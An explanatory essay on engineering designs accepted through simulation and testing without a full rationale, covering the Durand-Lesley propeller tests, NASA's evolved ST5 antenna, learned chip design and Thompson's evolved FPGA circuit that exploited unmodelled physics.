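# Engineering designs accepted on simulation and testing rather than understanding

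## Accepting a design because it passes its tests

Engineers usually expect to be able to explain why each part of a design has its shape and position. Some designs go into service without that explanation because they met their requirements in computer simulations and physical tests. Examples include spacecraft antennas, computer chips, aircraft software and load-bearing structures. Many come from search programs, which try large numbers of candidates and keep the best, and AI systems now produce some of them. Accepting designs this way is older than computers and not obviously bad, but how much confidence it justifies depends on what the tests covered.

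Take a steel beam that must carry 10 kilonewtons, about the weight of a small car, at the middle of a two-metre span. An engineer can size it on paper. For a solid rectangular bar of breadth *b* and depth *h*, resting on a support at each end, the greatest bending stress is

σ = 3PL / (2bh²)

where *P* is the load and *L* the span. The engineer can defend every term. Load and span multiply because a longer span gives the load more leverage. Depth enters as a square because a deeper bar has more steel and also holds that steel farther from the middle line, where it resists bending better. If the steel yields at 250 megapascals and the engineer allows only 150, a bar 50 millimetres broad has to be a little over 63 millimetres deep. A colleague can check each step. She can also work out that twice the load needs about 41 per cent more depth, and she can see what the formula leaves out, such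 as rust or a million repeated loadings.

Now suppose an engineer gives a search program the same span and load and tells it to use as little steel as possible. The program returns a lattice of curved struts that weighs a third as much. A workshop builds the lattice and hangs 10 kilonewtons from it, and it holds. The only explanation for why the fourth strut leans at 31 degrees may be that candidates with other angles scored worse.

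### The terms

A *design rationale* is the set of reasons why each part of a design is as it is, stated so that another engineer could check them. The bar has one. The lattice is an *opaque design*, meaning that its builders can show that it works but cannot give its design rationale. Opacity comes in degrees, since an engineer may know why lattices save weight in general but be unable to explain a particular strut.

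The load test is an *acceptance criterion*, a measurable condition that a design must meet before anyone builds or uses it. The program that found the lattice used an *objective function*, the score that a search or learning method tries to improve (usually called a fitness function in evolutionary methods). Here the score would be the weight of steel, plus a penalty for any candidate whose computed stress is too high. A *simulator*, a computer model that predicts how a design would behave if built, calculates the stress. The computed stress is a *proxy*, an easily computed measure that the program optimizes in place of the quantity that matters, which is whether the real lattice stays up for decades under a floor. Proxies are unavoidable, but a program comparing a million candidates has many more chances than a human designer to find one that does well on the proxy but not on the real quantity.

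A design's *operating envelope* is the range of conditions under which its builders mean it to work, and a test in one part of the envelope may not predict performance in the rest. In the late 1920s the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, developed a cowling, a metal shroud fitted over an air-cooled engine, that reduced drag and improved cooling. It raised the test aircraft's speed from 118 to 137 miles per hour. But the gain depended heavily on the shape of the airplane behind the cowling, according to Hansen's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling*. The cowling would have performed much less well on certain other aircraft of the day, such as a Bellanca or a Stinson, and each new airplane needed its own fitting.

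Last, an *unconstrained property* is a feature of a design that no acceptance criterion tests, leaving the designer free to choose it. The search program was given no requirement for how the lattice should behave in a fire or whether an inspector should be able to reach the inner joints, but the shape it returned determines both. A search program sets such properties by accident, but a designer with motives could set them on purpose.

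### Simulation, physical test and proof

Simulation can cover thousands of load cases, including ones too dangerous to stage, but its results describe the model, which may differ from the real structure. In August 1991 a crew was lowering the base of the Sleipner A offshore platform into the water by controlled ballasting when, at 99 metres, its ballast tanks imploded. Nobody died, but the loss came to 250 million US dollars. Zwart (2017) traces the failure to the finite element model, which divides a structure into a mesh of small pieces and computes the forces in each. Sleipner A was much smaller than its predecessors, and its engineers had scaled down the structure without scaling down the mesh, so the model underestimated the internal tensile forces, in some places by 47 per cent. Sleipner A was the twelfth structure of its type. Zwart regards extensive real-world use as the best justification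 such a model can have, but concludes that even this is not always enough.

A physical test is subject to the actual physics, including effects nobody thought to model. But it covers only a few specimens under a few conditions, and engineers have to rule out effects of the test rig itself.

*Formal verification* is mathematical proof that a model of a design meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. Simulation and testing cannot cover every input. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers, for example, has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs (around 3.4 × 10³⁸), far too many to try, but a proof can cover them all. The proof does not show that the specification is right. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, separates two questions: whether the checking tool is sound, meaning that any design it passes meets the formal specification, and whether that specification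 is faithful to what people wanted. A sound checker can pass a design that fails the real requirement if someone left part of that requirement out of the specification.

### Three grounds for trust

An engineer who signs off a design may be confident in it because they understand its rationale, because the finished artefact passed its checks, or because they trust the process that produced it.

Of these, understanding applies best to new situations. An engineer who knows why the bar is 63 millimetres deep can predict something about how it will respond to loads nobody has applied to it. But explanations can be wrong, and a neat one may discourage people from testing.

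A great advantage of checking an artefact directly is that its origin does not matter. Tan notes that deterministic checkers can decide whether an artefact has a formally stated property however it was produced. Similarly, a load test on a beam works the same way whether a professor, an evolutionary algorithm or a saboteur designed it. But passing a check provides very little evidence about properties or conditions that nobody chose to check.

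Trusting a process saves effort, since one careful examination of a method or tool can cover thousands of its outputs. In aviation, a formal procedure called *tool qualification* justifies relying on a software tool's output without checking it separately. The danger is that people use the process outside the range where it was shown to be reliable. *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge*, by Stacey, Eckert and colleagues, notes that a method's creators have no control over how others use it. Its example is Six Sigma, a set of techniques for reducing variation in manufacturing, which companies later applied to things as hard to measure as communication in product development; one of the researchers watched a company measure the distance between desks. Sleipner A also fits this pattern, because a familiar method of analysis was applied to a structure of unfamiliar size.

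Most real cases mix the three. Even for the paper-sized bar, the formula comes from mechanics, the yield strength comes from pulling samples of steel apart, and the assumption that the bar matches those samples rests on trust in the mill.

Tan's demonstration deliberately mixes them. It splits the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing, into 17 units of work and sets in advance how each will be accepted. An AI system wrote the program that generated the spar's geometry, and the result passed all 23 deterministic checks at the first attempt. Established software calculated the stresses. The results were favourable, but the plan required stronger evidence of mesh convergence (that the answer holds steady as the mesh gets finer), so the stress criteria did not pass and went to human judgement. The demonstration covers only one part, analysed by the person who devised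 the scheme, and Tan does not claim that the spar is structurally safe or certified.

### Propellers without a theory

Engineers relied on tests in place of explanation long before this software existed. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, thought this was normal. In *What Engineers Know*, an interview in the magazine Invention & Technology, he said one has to look hard to find cases in which theory was well worked out before practice. He gave the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics, as an example of the usual order.

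Walter Vincenti's best-known example, included in his 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, concerns airplane propellers. During the First World War, designers needed to know how a propeller of a given shape would perform, but no theory could reliably predict it. One theory treated the propeller as a thin disc that speeds up the air passing through it. Another divided each blade into short strips and added up the forces on them. A propeller changes the airflow its blades meet, and this effect was hard to calculate.

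William Durand and Everett Lesley, at Stanford University, worked around the gap by *parameter variation*, which means choosing the features that define a design, changing them in regular steps, measuring every combination, and tabulating the results. Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* describes the first batch of models. The main feature was pitch, the distance a propeller would advance in one turn if it cut through air as a screw cuts through wood. Durand and Lesley gave it three values: 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 of the diameter. Four other features had two options each: the pitch was uniform or varied along the blade, the blade was narrow or wide, its outline was either nearly straight or curved and tapering, and its driving face was flat or cambered. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 propellers, each three feet across and shaped by hand from sugar pine.

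Each model ran in a wind tunnel, mostly at air speeds of about 30 and 40 miles per hour and over a range of revolutions, while the experimenters recorded thrust and torque. To carry the results over to full-size propellers they used a law of similitude. Let *V* be the air speed, *N* the revolutions per second and *D* the diameter. For propellers of the same shape running at the same value of *V*/*ND*, force should vary with the square of the speed and the square of the diameter. With ρ for the density of the air, the thrust is then

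T = ρV²D² · C(V/ND)

and the function *C* is what the tunnel supplies: one measured curve for each shape. No one has to know why the curve bends where it does.

Durand and Lesley devoted much of their work to checking the tunnel itself. They recalibrated the torque spring daily. They tested four propellers of one shape, from 30 to 48 inches across, which all had substantially the same coefficients. They also narrowed the air stream to see when its edge began to affect the readings. Thrust and torque readings were several per cent too high with a stream four feet across, but the effect was gone near the full width of five and a half feet.

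According to *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023), the tests ran from 1916 to 1926 and covered 125 propellers, and aircraft engineers used the catalogue of results for many years to match propellers to engines and airframes. Durand had planned from the start to compare the model results with those of full-size propellers in free flight, and he and Lesley published such a comparison in 1926.

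A designer who chose a propeller from this catalogue had part of a rationale. He could say that a pitch ratio of 0.7 did better than 0.5 at the speed he cared about, and by how much, but not what the air was doing to cause the difference. By comparing neighbouring designs, he could also judge whether a small carving error would matter. People had chosen all five features because they already had ideas about what mattered in a blade. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) is about another use of testing, in which research engineers compare experiment with theory to judge how well the theory will serve as a design tool.

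### From the grid to the search loop

Engineers still use parameter variation, now often on simulators. Dakota's *Parameter Studies*, a page in the manual for an engineering software toolkit, describes using it to probe trouble spots and verify that a simulation is robust over the range of interest, and combining it with optimization. But as features are added, the number of possible designs quickly becomes too large to cover. A design with 100 features and two options for each has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, more than 10³⁰.

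A search method looks for one good design without mapping how all the possible designs perform. The program proposes a candidate, a simulator or a test scores it, and the program keeps what improved the score, repeating this process perhaps millions of times. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of designs, make altered and recombined copies, and discard the low scorers. Gradient-based optimization calculates how a small change in each feature would affect the score, then shifts all the features at once in the direction that improves it. In reinforcement learning, a program builds a design through a series of decisions, receives a reward for the result, and adjusts itself to make well-rewarded decisions more likely.

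In the interview, Vincenti used the psychologist Donald Campbell's phrase "blind variation and selective retention" to describe how people acquire brand-new knowledge. "Blind" meant that nobody could foresee the outcome, not that the variation was random. His example was the Britannia Bridge in Wales. In the 1840s, Robert Stephenson and his colleagues proposed running trains through two wrought-iron box beams with spans of 450 feet. Without a theory, they relied on tests and found that the main problem was local buckling in the upper plates. Few bridges of the type followed, but what the engineers had learned about thin-walled structures was later used in cranes, ships' hulls and eventually aircraft.

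An automated loop can differ most from the older practice in the knowledge it produces. Stephenson's group built a bridge and gained knowledge that others could use. A search program may deliver only the design, with no recorded reason for any feature except that some other candidate scored lower. Unless somebody studies the result afterwards, its builders can rely only on the checks and their trust in the process. The same is true when the designer is an AI system, even if, as some argue, a system that only outputs designs is safer than one that acts.

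For an evolved antenna, a chip layout or the software in a diesel car, the practical questions are what people checked before they accepted it, what they left unchecked, and how much of its rationale anyone could have stated.

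## NASA's evolved spacecraft antenna and learned radio-chip design

The evolved antenna is unusually well documented because its designers published both the score their search used and the tests they ran. It flew on Space Technology 5 (ST5), a NASA mission that launched three satellites of about 25 kilograms each on 22 March 2006 to test new components and measure the Earth's magnetic field.

### What the mission required

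Each satellite needed two antennas, one on its top deck and one on its bottom deck, to exchange data with the ground. The original plan put the satellites in a long elliptical orbit reaching about 35,000 kilometres from Earth, where they would communicate with a 34-metre dish. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) sets out the plan's requirements.

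The main requirement concerned gain, which measures how strongly an antenna radiates in a particular direction compared with an imaginary antenna that spreads the same power evenly in all directions. Engineers express gain in decibels, where 0 means equally strong, 3 means twice as strong, and −5 means about a third as strong. ST5 used circularly polarized waves, whose electric field rotates as they travel, so the unit is the dBic (the *c* stands for circular). The antenna needed a gain of at least 0 dBic in every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from the zenith, the direction straight out from the deck. The requirement did not cover angles closer to the zenith because the satellites' orientation meant that the Earth would not be there.

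The antenna also had to accept power from its cable without reflecting much of it back. Engineers measure this by the voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR), the ratio of the highest to the lowest voltage along the cable, which is 1 for a perfect match. The limit was 1.2 at the transmitting frequency of 8,470 megahertz, which means reflecting less than 1 per cent of the power. At the receiving frequency, about 7,209 megahertz, the limit was 1.5, or 4 per cent. The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and 15 across.

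NASA gave the contract to the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, whose engineers used conventional methods and software to design a quadrifilar helix, an antenna made of four wires wound in a spiral. It did not strictly meet the gain requirement, but the mission's managers accepted it because it came closer to a "desired" pattern that NASA had also issued, which rose from 0 dBic at 40 degrees to 4 dBic at 90.

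### How the search built an antenna

Meanwhile Lohn's group, based mainly at NASA's Ames Research Center, worked independently on an evolutionary design. Based on their experience with wire antennas, its members chose four identical arms rising from one feed point, each turned 90 degrees from its neighbour, and then used the program to find the arms' shape.

The program represented an arm as a tree of commands. The arm started with a feed wire 0.4 centimetres long, pointing straight up. The "forward" command added a wire of a given length and radius and moved the current position to its end. Three "rotate" commands, one for each axis, changed the direction of the next wire. The wire forked wherever the tree did. The program kept the arm within one quarter of the space above the deck, then copied it into the other three quarters.

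A population of 200 such trees went through repeated rounds of scoring, selection and alteration. The score had three parts, multiplied together, and lower was better:

F = vswr × gain × outlier

The first factor penalized a poor match, most heavily when the VSWR was near or over the limit. For example, a transmitting VSWR of 1.3 counted as 1.6. Anything under 1.1 counted as 1.1, so a design got no credit for going lower. For the second factor, the program calculated the gain every 5 degrees across the region from 40 to 90 degrees off zenith, in nearly 800 directions. It added up how far the gain in each direction fell short of 0.5 dBic, divided the total by 10, and added 1. The third factor was 1 plus 0.1 for each direction where the gain was not above zero.

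Suppose ten directions have a gain of −1 dBic and all the others are fine. Each weak direction falls short by 1.5, so the second factor is 1 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.5. The third is 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. The design therefore scores five times worse than one with no weak directions, which pushes the program to improve weak directions before those that are already adequate.

The target was 0.5, above the required 0, to leave room for errors in the simulator, the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, version 4 (NEC4). NEC4 calculates the currents in the wires and the waves they radiate. The spacecraft was 13 to 15 wavelengths across, so simulating all of it would have taken too long. Lohn and colleagues instead treated the deck in NEC4 as an infinite metal plane during the search, and afterwards checked the designs on a finite plane with the shape and size of the real deck.

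They also allowed for imperfect manufacture. The program evaluated each design several times with small random changes to the joint angles and wire radii, and kept the worst result as its score, so a shape that worked only if every bend was perfect would score badly. Designs evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies, though this was not a requirement. The process is a little like comparing neighbouring propellers in Durand's tables, except that the program discarded the details of the variations it tested.

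A second algorithm in the same project did not allow branches. It described an arm by the coordinates of four points, 12 numbers in all. Its target gain was 3 dBic, and its score did not include VSWR. The group built the best antenna that each algorithm produced.

### What the tests found

The branching antenna, ST5-3-10, was tested in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs reflections, at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Lohn and colleagues describe it as 100 per cent compliant with the performance requirements, but the VSWR they measured was slightly above the limit. They attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the values would meet the specification after proper matching. They may well have been right, and they suggested a simple fix for the flight version, but at that point they had predicted compliance on this criterion without yet measuring it.

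The measured gain fell steeply within 20 degrees of the zenith. Lohn and colleagues called this acceptable because the mission did not need those angles.

Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008), in *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, called the performance of the evolved antennas and the helix comparable. But Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, wrote that both of the first evolved antennas outperformed the helix. The comparison is difficult partly because the helix was designed for the "desired" pattern and was strongest between 75 and 90 degrees, while the evolved antennas were designed for the required pattern.

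The clearest comparison came from a mock-up of the spacecraft with an antenna on each deck. Linden, Hornby and colleagues report an efficiency of 38 per cent with two helices, 80 per cent with one helix and one evolved antenna, and 93 per cent with two evolved antennas. These figures may not apply directly to the mission, because the measured patterns published with them are labelled ST5-104-33, which is not the design that flew. The satellites that flew also had one antenna of each kind, so the relevant figure is nearer to 80 than to 93 per cent.

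### The orbit changes

ST5 was supposed to fly as a secondary payload on another mission's rocket, but no suitable launch turned up. According to *Space Technology 5* (Carlisle, Webb and Slavin, 2004), the project moved to its own small rocket, a Pegasus XL. That rocket could not reach the planned orbit, so the new orbit passed over the poles, between about 300 and 4,500 kilometres up. By then the project was two years past its critical design review, when a design is supposed to be settled, and was well into building hardware.

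The change of rocket affected the antennas because of where the ground stations were. Over the 90-day mission, the highest part of the orbit would drift south, and the station with the best view would be McMurdo in Antarctica. Its 10-metre dish had less than a tenth of the area of the 34-metre dishes in the original plan. From the lower orbit, a station could also appear near the antenna's zenith. So NASA added a requirement of at least −5 dBic from 0 to 40 degrees, a range the original specification did not cover. By then, the evolved antenna was already in flight-qualification testing.

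ST5-3-10 could not meet the new requirement, and people could explain exactly why from the symmetry of its four arms. A wire does not radiate along its own length, so only horizontal currents radiate straight up. If the horizontal part of the current in a short piece of one arm is (*a*, *b*), the matching pieces of the other arms, turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, carry (−*b*, *a*), (−*a*, −*b*) and (*b*, −*a*). These currents sum to zero, and because the arms share a feed and the pieces are at the same height, their radiation straight up cancels. The same is true for every other piece, so the antenna has a null at the zenith, meaning it radiates nothing straight up, whatever the shape of the arm.

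The symmetry argument was more useful than the chamber measurement, which showed only that one antenna was weak overhead. Because of the symmetry, every antenna the search could produce had the same defect, so running it again with a new score would not have helped. The group switched to a single arm.

They made other changes too, each addressing something the first score had left out. Branching antennas had proved difficult to make precisely enough, so the new arm could not branch. The satellites would be spinning and needed an even signal all the way round, so the group replaced the outlier factor with one that penalized variation in gain around each ring of directions. The four-armed design had probably got much of that evenness from its symmetry, and without that symmetry the score had to include evenness explicitly.

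The revised gain penalty also set a target and a floor for each angle off the zenith. Write *g* for the calculated gain, *t* for the target and *o* for the floor:

- if *g* ≥ *t*, the penalty is 0
- if *o* ≤ *g* < *t*, it is *t* − *g*
- if *g* < *o*, it is (*t* − *o*) + 3(*o* − *g*)

The program multiplied this penalty by a weight for the angle. From the zenith down to 80 degrees, the target was 2 dBic and the floor 0, so a gain of −1 gave a penalty of 2 + 3 = 5. At the transmitting frequency, the weight was 4.0 at 70 degrees but only 0.4 at the zenith, so the weighted penalty for that gain was 20 at 70 degrees and 2 at the zenith. Carlisle and Webb, in *Space Technology 5*, later wrote that the antenna was designed to maximize gain towards the zenith, which is hard to reconcile with those weights. The scoring formula is a better guide to the antenna's purpose than that description.

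The new antenna, ST5-33-142-7, was ready in less than a month, and chamber tests at Goddard confirmed that it met the requirements. According to NASA's brief *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the group built and tested two new designs in that time, and the mission approved one.

The evolved antenna and the conventionally designed helix both performed poorly at the zenith, and both had been made for a specification that did not cover it. The problem therefore should not be blamed on the evolved antenna being hard to understand. According to Carlisle and colleagues, the helix, which had a sharp dip at the zenith, would still have worked well with the 34-metre dishes but not with the one at McMurdo. Before the change, the project had planned to fly the evolved antenna on one or two satellites as a backup. Afterwards it flew on all three with equal status, partly because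 it could be redesigned quickly and more cheaply than the helix.

But the circumstances were favourable. Everybody knew that the orbit had changed, the engineers had measured the antenna outside the required angles and kept the results, and the symmetry made the cause obvious. An unconstrained property is more dangerous when operating conditions drift unnoticed or when nobody has measured the property. A designer could also leave a property unconstrained on purpose, which matters more for cryptography than for antennas.

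### How much anyone understood

NASA's *Evolved Antenna* (2004), a page on the mission's website, explained the antenna's odd shape by saying that "most human antenna designers would never think of such a design". People can easily exaggerate statements like this into the claim that nobody understands the antenna.

The physics was not in doubt. NEC4 calculates the current in every piece of wire, so information about the antenna's electrical behaviour was available. The engineers could also explain some of the most important features, including the null in the first version. Carlisle and colleagues attributed the evolved antenna's efficiency of over 90 per cent to its not needing a matching network, the extra circuitry between cable and antenna that the helix required, and another engineer could check that explanation.

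Nobody explained the individual bends. The tree of commands only describes how to build the antenna, and it includes unnecessary steps. In ST5-3-10, it contained runs of up to a dozen rotations where two would have fixed the angle. Jason Lohn, who led the project, told SpaceRef in *'Borg' Computer Collective Designs NASA Space Antenna* that the search kept the designs "that approached what we asked for", which is about as much explanation as there is for any particular bend.

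The group's next project came closer to having a full rationale. For TDRS-C, a NASA communications satellite, Linden and colleagues evolved a crossed-element Yagi, a familiar type of antenna made of a row of metal crosses along a common axis. The program chose only the height, spacing and sizes. About 150 runs, followed by two rounds of local improvement, produced 23 finalists, one of which exceeded the specification. The score did not include side lobes, the unwanted beams that leak out at an angle, although they mattered to the mission. They were small anyway. Linden and colleagues attribute this to the high gain along the axis, which makes sense because power sent forward cannot also go sideways. Leaving a property out of the score is fairly safe when an engineer has a reason like that to expect the optimized design to have it anyway.

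Could somebody now work out why the ST5 antenna has its shape? One suitable method is characteristic mode analysis. According to IEEE's *Characteristic mode analysis*, Garbacz formulated it in 1968 and Harrington and Mautz refined it in 1971, after which engineers largely neglected it for decades. It starts from the same kind of matrix that a program like NEC4 uses to relate voltages and currents on the wires. Split that matrix into a part *R*, which accounts for the power radiated away, and a part *X*, which accounts for energy stored around the antenna. The method then looks for current patterns *J* that satisfy

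X J = λ R J

Each solution is a mode, a pattern in which the shape tends to carry current regardless of where the feed cable is attached. If λ is close to zero, the mode is resonant and radiates readily, and if λ is large, the mode mostly stores energy. The position of the feed determines which modes are active. WIPL-D (2022), a company that makes electromagnetic simulation software, gives the example of a straight wire fed at its centre. The wire's first and third modes respond, but its second does not because it has no current at the feed. This explains why the wire resonates at some frequencies and not at others.

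The ST5 antenna produces circular polarization, which requires two crossed components of the electric field a quarter of a cycle apart. Engineers often create this delay with a phasing circuit, but the evolved antenna has none, so the delay must come from the bent wire. To learn how, engineers could use a mode analysis to show which current patterns supply the two components. Repeating the analysis while altering one bend at a time would show which bends control the delay. This would explain the features that matter and might also reveal that some bends do very little.

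Tools that could help explain the antenna's shape exist. Cabedo Fabrés's doctoral thesis applied characteristic modes to wire and planar antennas, arguing that they give physical insight that other classical design methods do not. *Antenna Element Design Using Characteristic Mode Analysis* (Adams, Genovesi and colleagues, 2022) reviews recent applications. WIPL-D's software, which Linden and colleagues had used to refine the TDRS-C antenna, had a characteristic mode solver by 2022. But nobody appears to have published such an analysis of either ST5 antenna. The shape remains unexplained mainly because no one has had a strong reason to explain it. The mission lasted three months, and a new antenna takes less than a month to evolve, so a careful study of the old one is hard to justify to a project manager.

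The flight added only modest evidence. Carlisle and Webb report that the evolved antennas were used extensively throughout the mission and "performed very well", but they give no measurements of gain in orbit.

### Replacing the simulator with a learned model

The search for ST5's antenna used a program that solved the equations of electromagnetism for every candidate design. In December 2024, a Princeton-led team published a method in *Nature Communications* that uses a neural network for most of that work.

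The Princeton team designs the metal structures on chips for very high radio frequencies, such as those used by newer wireless networks. These structures guide and combine signals and match one part of the circuit to the next. Engineers usually start from regular shapes and adjust their dimensions. The Princeton method divides the available area into a grid of tiny squares, each either metal or empty. Even a 20 by 20 grid has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10¹²⁰, and most of them don't resemble anything an engineer would draw.

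Solving the equations for each candidate would be far too slow for a search of any size, so the team trained a network on examples from a conventional simulator to predict the electrical behaviour of a new pattern directly. A search using these predictions can produce a design in minutes. The team demonstrated the method on individual structures and on complete broadband circuits.

A learned model adds a second approximation, because it approximates a simulator that itself only approximates the real device. Lohn's group knew roughly where their simulator, NEC4, was inaccurate, so they built in margins and checked the finite deck. A learned model is likely to be least reliable for patterns unlike its training examples, and a search may well end up among those patterns, just as evolved designs can exploit errors in a conventional simulator. Running the finished design through the full solver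 removes much of this risk, and measuring the fabricated chip removes more.

When Princeton announced the work, Kaushik Sengupta, who led it, said that humans cannot really understand the resulting structures, but that these designs can work better. He also said that human designers still had to correct pitfalls. The system sometimes produces designs that fail.

His remark about understanding needs the same qualification as the claims about the ST5 antenna, because the physics is just as well known and engineers can calculate the currents in a finished structure. But people decide much less of the design. Lohn's group chose four symmetrical arms, which let them see at once why the first antenna failed overhead and what to do about it. A free pattern of squares has no such structure to reason from. An engineer could still try a mode analysis on the structures that radiate, since the method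 covers flat metal shapes as well as wires, but it would probably take much longer than the few minutes spent on the design.

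## An evolved circuit that used physics its testers had not modelled

The searches behind the ST5 antenna and the Princeton chips scored their candidates with a model of the physics, so a candidate gained nothing from effects the model left out. Adrian Thompson, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes an experiment at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s in which a computer wrote each candidate circuit onto a real chip and measured what the circuit did, instead of using a model.

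### The experiment

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections depend on bits stored in the chip's memory. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of a larger grid. Each cell could exchange signals with its four neighbours and compute a simple logical function of them. Configuring one cell took 18 bits, so a whole circuit took 1,800 bits, which can be set in 2¹⁸⁰⁰ ways, or roughly 10⁵⁴².

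The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the input against a clock, or against the charging of a capacitor, but Thompson allowed no clock and no parts outside the chip. A signal passes through a cell in under 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds. Many people thought the task impossible with 100 cells.

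The search began with 50 random strings of bits. To score a string, the computer set up the chip with it and played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order, while an integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. If *i* is the reading for one burst, the score was proportional to

|k₁ Σ₁ i − k₂ Σ₁₀ i|

where Σ₁ adds the readings for the 1 kHz bursts and Σ₁₀ those for the 10 kHz bursts. Taking the absolute value meant that a circuit could do well with either tone high. The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ differ by less than 1 per cent, but they mattered. Thompson chose them so that a circuit that simply copied its input to its output scored zero. When both were set to 1, a slight bias in the measurement gave those useless circuits a small score, and the search never got past them. An earlier scoring method, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold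 between logical 0 and 1, had also failed.

Each new generation kept the best string unchanged and bred 49 others from the better-ranked ones, with an average of 2.7 mutations per string. Scoring 50 candidates at five seconds each takes about four minutes, so 5,000 generations take about two weeks. By generation 220, the best circuit mostly copied its input. At generation 3,500, its output looked perfect on an oscilloscope except for rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100.

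### What was odd about it

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson used a program that picked a cell at random, clamped it (fixed its output at a constant 0 or 1), and ran a longer test than the original one. If the score held up, the program left the clamp in place. Only 32 of the 100 cells turned out to matter, and some of those had no connected path by which they could affect the output. Clamping one of these cells still severely degraded the circuit, so they must have been influencing their neighbours through something other than the normal wiring. Thompson suggested the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

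The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. During the run the chip's case was at 31 °C, give or take about 5 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. It had some margin, since any tone above 4.5 kHz gave a steady 5 volts and any tone below 1.6 kHz a steady 0. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. The dividing frequencies shifted each time. When the chip was hot, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 for a small fraction of the time, and when it was cold, the output for the 1 kHz tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts. The circuit's only way of keeping time was the natural behaviour of its components, which varies with temperature.

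The same configuration scored about 7 per cent lower in a different region of the same chip, and its performance also fell on another chip of the same model. Another 100 generations of evolution in the new region restored perfect performance.

### Taking the circuit apart

Unlike the bends in NASA's antenna, this circuit has had a serious attempt at explanation, by Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell.

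They first treated it as ordinary digital logic and drew it as a diagram of gates with three parts. Parts A and B contained several feedback loops, and part C was built around one loop that supplied the output. Whenever the input was high, the gates in A and B forced one another to fixed values, so all activity there should have stopped within about 20 nanoseconds.

The circuit's output changed only when the input dropped from high to low, and it settled on the right answer within 200 nanoseconds of the drop. So the circuit was measuring how long the input had been high, which was 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one. But according to the diagram, nothing in the circuit was changing for nearly all of that time, which made its success harder to understand.

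Thompson and Layzell checked in several ways whether the circuit was active during a pulse. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during each pulse. They also routed internal signals to the chip's pins one at a time. This sometimes stopped the circuit working, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while it was working and saw no activity during the pulse. In case very short pulses were circulating unseen, they built a detector for them out of two cells, and it found none.

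They also tried to reproduce the circuit outside the FPGA. A simulation never separated the tones, whatever delays and stray capacitances they assumed, and neither did a copy they built from separate small chips with similar relative delays. The timing therefore depended on some property of the FPGA itself.

Thompson and Layzell found a useful clue in the first of the circuit's ancestors to respond to frequency. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate, even though the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. They differed only in details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

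This let Thompson and Layzell explain most of the final circuit. When a pulse ends, part A begins to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and within the first 100 nanoseconds parts B and C turn the difference into a steady high or low output. They understood this stage well enough to simulate it. They also explained why the unconnected cells matter. The circuit depends on the delays of the signals from A to B and C, and all of the unconnected cells lie on or next to the paths of those signals. Varying the delays in simulation had a similar effect to interfering with the cells.

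They could not explain how the chip retained the length of the pulse while all of its gates were static. They ruled out hidden circuit activity, gates hovering between 0 and 1, and the chip heating itself. They guessed that an unknown stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse. Bird and Layzell's later paper, *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, still describes this only as a possibility.

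### What a five-second test cannot see

Even a partial explanation helped to make up for the short tests that a search requires. Thompson and Layzell pointed out that short tests miss two kinds of trouble. One is slow change in the components or surroundings, such as ageing. The other comes from the circuit's own dynamics, because even a simple system with feedback can behave normally for a long time and then change abruptly, perhaps permanently, with no outside cause. If a circuit misbehaves briefly about once an hour, a five-second test has roughly a 1 in 700 chance of catching it, so the search could easily accept the circuit as a solution.

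Thompson and Layzell concluded from their analysis that this circuit was highly unlikely to misbehave in the long term. The gates return to the same fixed state every time the input goes high. This happens a thousand times a second even with the slow tone, so the gates cannot gradually drift into some strange pattern.

This explanation is a much better reason for confidence than another few hours of testing. However, the reset applies to the logic states, and whatever stores the pulse length is evidently not one of them, so it could in principle carry something over from one pulse to the next. The explanation also does not help predict whether the circuit will work on a new chip, because nobody knows which property of the chip to measure.

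### The oscillator that was a radio

Layzell found odder behaviour on a board he designed, on which a computer could connect components through programmable switches. He ran a search that could use ten transistors but no capacitors, and scored the resulting circuits on how well they produced a steady 25 kHz oscillation.

Randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so a score based on oscillation alone could not guide the search. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. In 10 of 20 runs the search found a real oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But when he looked at some other high-scoring circuits on an oscilloscope, he saw only a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, with the board's copper tracks acting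 as an aerial, and that the signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score.

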